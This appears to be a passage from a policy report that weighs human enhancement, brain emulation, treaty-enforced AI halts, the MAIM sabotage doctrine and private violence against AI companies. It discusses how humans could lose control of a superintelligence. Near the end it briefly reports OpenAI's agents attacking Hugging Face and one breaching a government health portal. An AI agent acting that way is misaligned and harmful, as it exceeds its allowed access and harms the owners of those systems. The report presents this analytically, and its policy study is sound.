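A government that learned of a rival's enhancement programme might start its own, or hurry to build AGI before the rival's enhanced scientists grew up. Governments might also quarrel over who may use the technology, which would make it harder for them to agree on limits for AI. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* describes how the pressure to win could tempt even well-meaning groups to take shortcuts. It adds that advanced technology may reach rich countries within a few years and poor ones much later.

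Benson-Tilsen's answer is to make enhancement widely available. He argues that a minority in control of a powerful technology can use it to escape everyone else's rules, but if most people benefit, the majority becomes better at restraining those who behave dangerously. That may be true, but he cannot guarantee wide access, and a government that saw enhancement as a military advantage would have strong reason to keep it secret. Genetic methods offer some protection because they are slow. A state that began a genetic programme in 2030 would not have its first scientists until the 2050s, which would give other states time to notice and negotiate. Methods that enhance adults would not give them that time.

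### Harm to children who did not consent

Unlike an adult who volunteers for an experiment on her brain, an embryo cannot consent to being selected or edited. If either procedure caused illness, the child would suffer for a choice that other people made, perhaps because they hoped she would save the world. She might also feel obliged to work on alignment even if she would prefer another career.

Supporters reply that no child consents to her genes, and that the same technology could prevent a great deal of disease. There is also some evidence against hidden medical harm within the ordinary range of genetic scores for intelligence. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found that British siblings with higher scores reported slightly better health and were slightly less neurotic than their brothers and sisters. This is reassuring about embryo selection, which picks among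 genomes the parents could have produced anyway, but we can infer little from it about a genome ten standard deviations above the average, or about errors introduced by editing.

One careless group could cause this harm even if everyone else waited. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested doing enhancement research somewhere like Singapore or Costa Rica, where the size of the investment might persuade the authorities not to interfere. This would save time, but it would let the most permissive country decide for everyone, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

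### The association with eugenics

In the twentieth century, governments in the United States and Europe sterilised hundreds of thousands of people in the name of improving heredity. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* thought the case for enhancement repeated the exaggerated promises, unsound details and appeal to prejudice of eugenics. The commenter added that many earlier eugenicists had also meant well, and asked for a detailed argument that enhancement would go better this time.

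Benson-Tilsen replied that eugenics lets people in power decide which traits are good, whereas he wants parents to decide for their own children. He proposed protecting that freedom in law, forbidding clinics from pushing parents towards particular choices, and funding research to make the scores work equally well for people of every ancestry. He also argued that critics should judge the technology together with these safeguards, not on its own.

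This is a good answer to the charge that he is a eugenicist, but others may use the technology without his safeguards. Companies he does not control already sell tests for intelligence. The distinction also does little to protect AI safety's reputation. Politicians who hear that people worried about AI also want to breed geniuses may not listen to the explanation, and researchers who have never supported enhancement would lose credibility along with those who do. That damage could happen at any time, including while governments are deciding whether to restrain AI, but the first enhanced researchers would not start work until the 2050s.

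## Emulating human brains before building advanced AI

Whole brain emulation, often called uploading, would create a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. An emulated adult researcher could begin work as soon as a computer ran the model, whereas enhanced children would need decades to grow up. Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested this approach, but Benson-Tilsen rejects it as too dangerous. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the standard plan for emulation, later made the best-known argument against rushing it.

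### Scanning, translation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan for emulating human brains, following a 2007 workshop of specialists in Oxford. The first step is a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice, probably with an electron microscope.

The next step, translation, turns the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, traces every neuron through them, and marks the synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other. It must also estimate how each neuron and synapse behaves, which is harder because an electron microscope shows a synapse's size and position but little of its chemistry.

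Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating from moment to moment how each neuron responds to the signals that reach it. The emulation also needs a body, either virtual or robotic, and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental deficits within days.

The builders of a brain emulation would not need to know how the brain produces thought. A program that imitates an old games console part by part will run the console's games even if the programmer doesn't understand them. Sandberg and Bostrom expect a brain emulation to work the same way if the list of parts is complete and the rules for each part are right.

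They distinguish eleven levels of detail, from broad mental functions down to quantum physics. Most of the workshop's participants thought emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Level 4 includes each neuron's connections and when it fires. Level 5 adds the voltages and currents within each cell, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters. Two participants thought a simpler model might be enough, while two others suspected that early emulations would have to track the states of individual protein complexes or their positions in the cell.

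The plan works only if there is some level of detail below which everything can safely be left out. For example, a few numbers might stand in for the thousands of molecules in a synapse. But emulation may be infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids, in which the smallest eddies affect the whole flow. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) still called the necessary level of detail a central, unresolved question.

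### How far the maps have come

Researchers now have complete wiring maps, or connectomes, of a worm and an adult fruit fly. The table shows where the field stood in late 2025, based mostly on Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map at the level of synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Whole nervous system, with about ten datasets from different individuals |
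| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, with over 50 million synapses; a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, but checking unfinished |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully checked 104 |

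The cubic millimetre of mouse brain has slightly fewer neurons than a whole fly brain but about ten times as many synapses, so counting neurons understates how much harder mammal brains are to emulate. The human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain.

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. The first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $10 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about 12 cents per neuron, even though human neurons are larger and more tangled than a fish's.

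Computing power is a smaller obstacle. One graphics chip can simulate an insect's nervous system. A simple mouse model would need one or two terabytes of memory, which a handful of large chips could supply. Supercomputers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used much simplified neurons and did not reproduce a real person's wiring.

Researchers know much less about how living brains behave than about how they are wired. Nobody has recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once, individually and fast enough to catch every signal. In mice the record is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this limit to last in mammals, so scientists would have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure, which they cannot yet do reliably even in worms.

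### What the worm and fly models can do

Biologists published the wiring of the C. elegans worm's nervous system in 1986, and forty years later nobody has emulated the whole animal. One of the best attempts, BAAIWorm, models 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. Its virtual worm wriggles towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. But its developers had to adjust the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms.

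The wiring only partly predicts what those neurons do. In another experiment, scientists measured how signals travelled between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons in living worms. The signals often did not follow the map, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

The leading fly model, which Philip Shiu and others published in *Nature* in 2024, contains about 127,400 neurons. The neurons all have identical properties, and each adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses in it multiplied by a single constant. Shiu's team chose that constant so that activating the fly's sugar sensors made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

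The team then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. According to a report by Zanichelli and four colleagues, including Shiu, 91% of the model's 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies. That is impressive for such a crude model, and good evidence that wiring explains much of these two behaviours. But the model leaves out the direct electrical links between cells, most of the chemistry that changes a fly's mood or alertness, and all learning, and its neurons are silent until stimulated.

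### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The figure matches the one for Shiu's 2024 model, which had no body. That earlier figure measured how often predictions about two sets of neurons were right, so it cannot show how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported the figure as 95%.

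Andregg also claimed that the fly needed only the connections, their strengths, whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, and the simple rule for firing. Two days later his company published a more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The legs run on separate software that other researchers had trained to imitate a walking fly. Eon's staff chose by hand how a few of the brain's output neurons would steer that software, although a real fly has more than a thousand of these neurons. Vision was "somewhat decorative" and had little effect on what the fly did. Feeding depends on MN9, the neuron that Shiu's team had used to tune the model, so the fly's feeding partly reproduces what the model was tuned to do.

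Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model has captured a fly's brain, because a model based on another animal's wiring may produce it too. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that, two weeks after Eon's announcement, a preprint described a network based on a worm's wiring that could control a virtual fly's body.

Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested a much better test, which is to teach an animal something, scan it, and see whether the emulation remembers. Eon's fly could not pass a test of new learning either, since Andregg concedes that it cannot form long-term memories. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed later demonstrations, including a fly brain that appeared to play a video game, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The game's developer had trained the system heavily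 on a single song, and the system made little use of its visual input.

Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon is extremely unlikely to meet that deadline, because the largest projects mapping the mouse brain in 2025 aimed to cover only 2–3% of it.

### Why pessimists want emulations

An emulation would have the values of the person whose brain it copied, so nobody would have to define human values mathematically or hope that training had instilled them. Its builders could pick someone with a long record of good judgement, and that person's friends could check whether the copy still seemed like the original. The emulation could still be unsafe, because small copying errors might make it insane, or its builders might copy a tyrant.

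Emulations could also do far more work than the people they copied. A thousand copies of one alignment researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would do 10,000 years of research in a year. But copies of one person would share her blind spots, and some experiments take a fixed amount of time however fast the researcher thinks. Sandberg and Bostrom also expect the first emulations to run slower than people if computing power turns out to be the bottleneck.

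Andregg makes a similar case to the public, arguing that an upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions", and fast enough to keep up with AI. His company hopes emulation will let people flourish alongside superintelligence, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think emulations would have to come first.

### Brain research may produce AI first

The main argument against the plan is that emulation research could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person. An emulation has to get nearly everything right, but an AI developer might need only one good idea, such as the rule by which the cortex learns. Using that rule would not give an AI human values, because a person's kindness depends on details of her brain, body and upbringing that an engineer looking for a better learning method would have no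 reason to copy.

The Oxford workshop deliberately avoided discussing social consequences, and Sandberg and Bostrom listed applications in AI among the benefits of emulation research. People worried about AI later came to see these applications as a danger, which they discussed at a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit. Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He warned that neuromorphic AI might be especially unsafe because its developers could end up with a mixture of parts borrowed from the brain that they understood less well than a system they had designed themselves.

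Some supporters of emulation want these discoveries. One of the three uses Andregg lists for the technology is "discovering intelligence algorithms that evolution invented". Eon could do this long before it emulated a human.

Supporters could reduce the danger by funding microscopes and tissue handling, which reveal the brain's structure, instead of research on how it learns. But they would soon have to study learning too, because researchers must build partial models and compare them with living brains to decide which details matter. AI companies would want any partial model of the cortex that learned well.

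### A second transition

Even if emulation worked perfectly, emulated people or the companies running them could still build a superintelligence. Humanity would then have to survive a second transition, from emulations to advanced AI. Bostrom contrasts this with building a safe superintelligence first, which would involve only one transition because the AI could help manage whatever came later.

The second transition might come quickly. Fast researchers would speed up AI development as well as alignment, and a working emulation would let them experiment on a human mind in ways nobody could try on a living patient. But they might also understand alignment far better by then, or be wise enough to wait. Developing emulation first is worthwhile only if this improvement outweighs the added danger of the emulation era.

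This example uses invented numbers to show how the two arguments fit together. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving if AI arrives in the ordinary way, and a 5% chance if neuromorphic AI arrives first. If emulations arrive first, it has an 80% chance of surviving the emulation era and then a 50% chance of surviving the second transition, or 40% overall.

An emulation programme affects these odds only if it changes which technology arrives first. Let f be the chance that, when it does, the winner is emulation and not neuromorphic AI. The average chance of survival in those cases is

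0.40f + 0.05(1 − f)

This is higher than 10% only if f is above one in seven, or about 14%. The table repeats the calculation for other baselines, assuming in each case that neuromorphic AI halves the chance of survival.

| Baseline survival | Lowest f at which the programme helps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | None |

Someone who puts the baseline above 40% should oppose the programme whatever her estimate of f, because even a successful emulation would lower humanity's chances. For a pessimist at 10%, f determines whether the programme helps or hurts over a wide range of the other assumptions. If neuromorphic AI were certain to kill everyone, the threshold for f would rise only to 25%. If the chance of surviving the second transition were 25% instead of 50%, the threshold would rise to 33%. The programme would be useless at every value of f only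 if the chance of surviving the second transition were 12.5% or less.

The worm's history suggests that f, the chance that emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI, is low. Researchers still have not emulated the worm, the first animal on the list, forty years after its wiring was published, while a useful idea about learning could come from a small part of any brain. A pessimist who puts f at one in ten should oppose the programme, even though she expects catastrophe without it.

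### Risks from the emulations themselves

The 80% chance of getting through the emulation era may be too high. Whoever controls the hardware could copy an emulation without its consent. A government could make a million copies of a loyal official, or a thief could steal a skilled weapons designer's file and use the emulation indefinitely. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If a hundred groups held copies of the same mind, the least careful group could determine how people first encountered a dangerous version of it.

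An emulation's owners could also change its values. Andregg advertises that uploads would be "editable", but editing undermines the main reason to trust them. A company could make a hundred copies, alter each one slightly, delete those that objected to their work, and copy the most obedient. After enough rounds, the workers might share little with the original person except her skills. An emulation could also edit itself, perhaps removing its need for rest and later its sympathy for people who still rested.

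Competition would reward such changes. The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that if anyone could copy workers cheaply, wages would fall towards the cost of running another copy. Emulations that gave up leisure or caution would win contracts from those that did not. Human governments might also be far too slow to restrain them. To emulations running a thousand times faster than people, a month's delay in passing a law would feel like 82 years.

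Emulated people could suffer terribly, too. The first human emulations would probably be faulty, and one that was in pain or badly confused might be unable to tell anyone. An owner could run a tortured copy thousands of times, and it could not escape or die. People already disagree about whether virtual flies are conscious. Andregg says that nobody knows what the virtual fly experiences, and his company is trying to give it a rich environment. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Waiting for an answer would be much harder to justify with an emulated human, who might desperately want the program to stop.

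Laws could limit some of these harms, for instance by giving emulations a right to refuse copying and editing, but legislators might not have enough time to prepare. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulation to arrive gradually if computing power is the last obstacle, with researchers emulating larger and larger animals before humans. If the last obstacle is scanning resolution or an understanding of neurons, one breakthrough could take researchers from simple animals to people very quickly. Computing power is now well ahead of scanning and neuroscience, which makes a sudden arrival more likely.

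### AI has stopped waiting for neuroscience

Early neural networks borrowed ideas from the brain, but recent progress in AI has come mainly from larger models, more computing power and better training. Companies did not need a map of the cortex to build systems that write most of their own developers' code. This is the best reply to the neuromorphic argument, because a discovery about the brain would make much difference only if it beat methods that are already improving very fast.

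The same fact makes emulation unlikely to arrive first. Many forecasts put AGI within ten or twenty-five years, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. AI could speed up their work, as it already has by tracing neurons. But an AI that could do most of the work of emulating a human brain could probably also do most AI research, so the dangerous system might exist before the emulation does.

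Bostrom thought in 2014 that promoting emulation made most sense for someone who was very pessimistic about aligning AI, was not too worried about neuromorphic AI or a second transition, and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. Many people are still that pessimistic about alignment, but the two technologies no longer look likely to arrive together. Suppose an emulation programme has a 2% chance of changing which one arrives first. With the earlier numbers, the programme raises humanity's chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points if f is 30%, which is a generous estimate, and lowers it by about 0.03 points if f is 10%.

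A long halt to AI development would make the bet matter much more, because it would give emulation decades to catch up. It would also make neuromorphic AI more tempting, since a rule against huge training runs might not stop a neuroscience laboratory from finding a way to build AI with far less computing power.

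## Halting AI by state force: treaty enforcement and sabotage

Human enhancement and brain emulation would both need decades of delay, which AI companies are unlikely to grant on their own. Two proposals would have governments impose a delay, by force if necessary. People often confuse them because both can end with one country attacking another's data centre. Under the first, countries agree to ban dangerous AI training and act against anyone who breaks the ban. Under the second, there is no ban, and each country threatens to disable a rival's project if it looks too dangerous. Pessimists wrote the first proposal. The second comes from people who want their own country to keep competing in AI, and one of their critics works at MIRI.

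### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky argued that the open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause for six months asked for far too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone in the world could use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would track every chip sold and not exempt their own militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wrote, the members should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

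He included outsiders because a ban that binds only its signatories is useless if any one country can kill everyone. He later conceded that most treaties do bind only their signatories, and that threatening a non-member would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. But the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that it pushed Iraq into a secret and more determined weapons programme.

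Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggested that nobody be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also wanted to outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods.

### What MIRI's draft treaty would monitor

Two months after the book came out, four MIRI researchers published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. An earlier treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had also proposed a worldwide moratorium. The MIRI treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4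 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would ban new training at a scale developers have already passed. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. They would pass 10²² in about a week, so some runs that legally need approval could escape notice.

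Limits on hardware also weaken over time, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. After four more years at that rate, a training run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now. The draft therefore bans research that makes AI more capable or training more efficient, and it has governments interview researchers and offer asylum to whistle-blowers. It also allows restrictions on brain-inspired AI and brain mapping if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence, so a halt meant to give brain emulation time to develop could end up banning some of the research needed for it.

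### Two countries to inspect, one to attack

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. If it received credible information about a secret project, it could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But both members would have to agree, so either could block an inspection of itself.

The draft sets a lower procedural bar for force. Any member state with "credible evidence" that somebody is building superintelligence, or is about to, may take Protective Actions, including military strikes. Unless the case is urgent, it should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and stop when the threat ends. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The state does not have to prove what its target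 intended, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as aimed at superintelligence.

It takes two countries to order an inspection but only one to launch an attack. MIRI's researchers argue that a slow vote could give a violator time to finish, and that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks it must to protect itself. They try to make waiting easier to accept by giving a member accused of cheating only 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. Even so, letting one member attack alone invites the unilateralist's curse, since the member with the most alarming intelligence acts first. The later review offers little protection against the United States or China, because either can veto a finding against itself.

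The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this, and that officials could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. It also says the treaty could backfire if leaders came to suspect a secret project elsewhere, because they might abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence themselves. Such a race could start quickly, since the draft lets countries keep their chips.

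### Sabotage without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an alternative they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

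The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that states have a reason to disable a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival can keep control of what it builds. A rival that keeps control could dominate them, and one that loses control endangers everybody. A state that expects its rivals to disable its project should therefore not start it.

Each country's intelligence services would watch its rivals, and each government would decide for itself when to act. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to set out the steps of escalation in advance, from spying to open hostilities, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals do not have to guess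 what the others are doing.

Like the pessimists, they think a full-speed recursion would probably lead to loss of control. Wang wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than themselves, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But they want states to keep competing in AI, and they reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. They add that no treaty will hold without verification and the threat of force. MIRI's draft has both, so their objection applies much better to a simple promise to pause.

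### When a state would attack

A state has reason to attack when the chance it gives to a rival's project ending in disaster or dominance, multiplied by the loss it would then suffer, is greater than the cost of attacking plus the risk of escalation. In symbols,

qL > C + rW

Here q is the believed chance of disaster or dominance, L is the loss, C is the direct cost of the attack, r is the chance that the attack starts a war, and W is the loss from that war. The inequality is a simplification made for this report, and the numbers that follow are invented.

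Suppose L is 100, W is 90, r is 10% and C is 1. The right-hand side is then 10, so the state attacks if q is above 10%. Two governments with the same intelligence reports can reach opposite decisions if one puts q at 5% and the other at 15%.

Now suppose that rivals run 100 large AI projects, of which two are dangerous and would certainly end in disaster or dominance. The state's analysts flag 90% of the dangerous projects, or 1.8 on average, along with some harmless ones.

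| Share of harmless projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6 | 8% | Hold back |
| 10% | 9.8 | 16% | Attack |
| 1% | 1.0 | 65% | Attack |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 95% | Attack |

When the analysts flag 10% of harmless projects, the state attacks more than five harmless projects for every dangerous one, and the figures for each attack seem to justify it. But if each attack has a 10% chance of starting a war, a dozen attacks have a 72% chance of starting at least one. If the analysts make even more errors, the state does nothing and the dangerous projects continue. Inspections that cut the false-alarm rate to 1% would prevent about 90% of the mistaken attacks, even if the government remained just as frightened.

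A very pessimistic government has less use for good intelligence. If it put the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, it would attack whenever q was above 1%. Since 2% of all projects are dangerous, it would attack any project it knew nothing about.

Mistaken attacks also weaken deterrence, because a developer has a reason to follow the rules only if rivals can tell that it is following them.

### Critics of MAIM and the replies

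Several critics objected that MAIM has no clear red line, meaning a point at which everyone knows that sabotage will begin. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that fully automated AI research is such a line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem deterred even though they don't know exactly how devastating it would have to be. But everybody notices when a country's power grid goes down, whereas AI systems take over research gradually and where outsiders can't see it, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a company had crossed the line.

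David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, argued that automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that if he is right, inspections would let states agree on an earlier line. Their reply is reasonable, but it implies that a safe version of MAIM needs many of the same mechanisms as a treaty.

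Another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, pointed out that states can see little of each other's AI development and that a sudden advance could surprise them. For now, frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide. Satellite photographs can show the buildings, but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a new model. If algorithms keep improving, smaller and more scattered sites will be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could eventually report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets, though they call this idea speculative.

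Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, warned that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Adding s, the chance that an attack succeeds, to the inequality gives sqL > C + rW and shows why waiting is difficult. If a rival improves its defences over the next year and s falls from 90% to 45%, the q needed to justify an attack rises from about 11% to 22%. A state that puts q at 15% would attack today but not next year. It may therefore strike before it has good evidence, because an attack may no longer work by the time the evidence arrives.

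Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause early or mistaken attacks, and they suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to being left behind. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers and that their proposals reduce them. This is convincing for the inspections and the agreed steps of escalation, but less so for the threat of sabotage. A government that hears its rivals discussing how to disable its data centres will want to protect them, which gives the rivals a reason to act sooner.

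Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state might choose less risky methods and would have to spend money on defences instead of research, though this is a more modest benefit than preventing superintelligence.

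Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney noted that a victim of sabotage may not know who did it, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not require knowing who attacked, since the attack works by stopping the project, whoever carried it out. But a nuclear-armed state that cannot identify its attacker may blame the wrong country, or mistake an accident for an attack.

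Treaty enforcement carries a similar danger. Suppose a nuclear war would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people, and a strike on a data centre would certainly stop the project. Somebody who thinks the project has a 90% chance of killing everyone would expect a strike to save lives on average, even if it were certain to cause a nuclear war. Somebody who puts the chance at 1% would expect it to save lives only if the risk of war were below 1.6%. Leaders of a nuclear power might also feel they had to retaliate because they had said they would.

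### How people heard "airstrike"

The day after Yudkowsky's article appeared, a Fox News reporter asked the White House press secretary about its prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and some people in the room laughed. Vice reported in a headline that an AI theorist considered nuclear war preferable to advanced AI. The headline had some basis, since the article ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Others went further and accused him of calling for violence, or for nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign.

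Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that all law rests on force. He said that people who defy a law go to prison, and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that cause hunger, or a war. He had named these consequences so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty was not worth them. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force, and said he did not support private violence against officials whose laws he thought wrong. He had meant that treaty members should destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He thought they should say so clearly in advance, arguing that both world wars began when governments misjudged what others would fight over.

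He is right that a ban does little if nobody will enforce it, but it is doubtful that the force he described would be lawful. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and building a data centre is not an armed attack. MIRI's draft treaty claims that this right extends to pre-emptive action against superintelligence, which many governments would dispute. The draft's commentary acknowledges that similar treaties often leave threats of force unstated.

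The damage to credibility is hard to measure. One commenter who thought Yudkowsky had not advocated violence still worried that AI companies would write him off as a lunatic and that the whole alignment community would suffer. Yudkowsky had warned in 2021 that frightening the public would lose a great deal of goodwill.

Defenders of plain speech can point out that two months after the article, the heads of leading AI companies signed the public statement on extinction risk. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, called for a ban on superintelligence, as VOA reported. The article may have helped make such demands respectable. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a model far more capable than its predecessors, two weeks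 before the article, and Geoffrey Hinton began his public warnings five weeks after it, so the article's own effect could be small. The article may also have brought the idea of a treaty to a wide audience while leading that audience to associate such a treaty with bombing.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that MIRI's plan depends on, agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing says "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit that he also expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced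 models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA noted that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

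None of this limits how powerful an AI either country may train, but the incident channel could still prevent a war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely use would be after an AI agent from one country breaks into computer systems in the other. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Australia said that one of them had also breached a government health data portal. If an agent did the same in China, officials there might take it for an American attack, and a quick explanation from Washington could stop them from retaliating. Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel lowers r in the inequality, the chance that a clash becomes a war, but only inspections would help a state tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

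Competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. MIRI's draft would require the United States to give up that lead. Trump has said he opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

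A public policy of sabotage could make even these results harder to keep. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that on 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said Washington was not "pursuing the strangulation of China". Chinese leaders would have trouble believing this if the United States announced that it was ready to disable their most advanced AI projects.

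Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite, that the threat of sabotage will push wary states towards inspections. It might, if a state thought openness would protect it. But in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. MIRI's treaty would require China to declare where all its large AI chip clusters are, and Chinese officials would know that American planners could use the list to choose targets.

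## Threats and violence by individuals

Yudkowsky wants governments to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but he opposes private violence against AI companies. So do other leading pessimists and the two best-known protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. No prominent pessimist has proposed such violence, but this report includes it because someone else may accept the pessimists' premises, conclude that violence is justified, and act alone. Two incidents in San Francisco may be examples, though no court has yet established what happened in either.

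### The lockdown at OpenAI

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns within the law to halt the most advanced AI development. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Elmore expelled two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to engage in civil disobedience. In 2024 the two founded Stop AI, which held protests against OpenAI. Its rules forbade violence, even against property.

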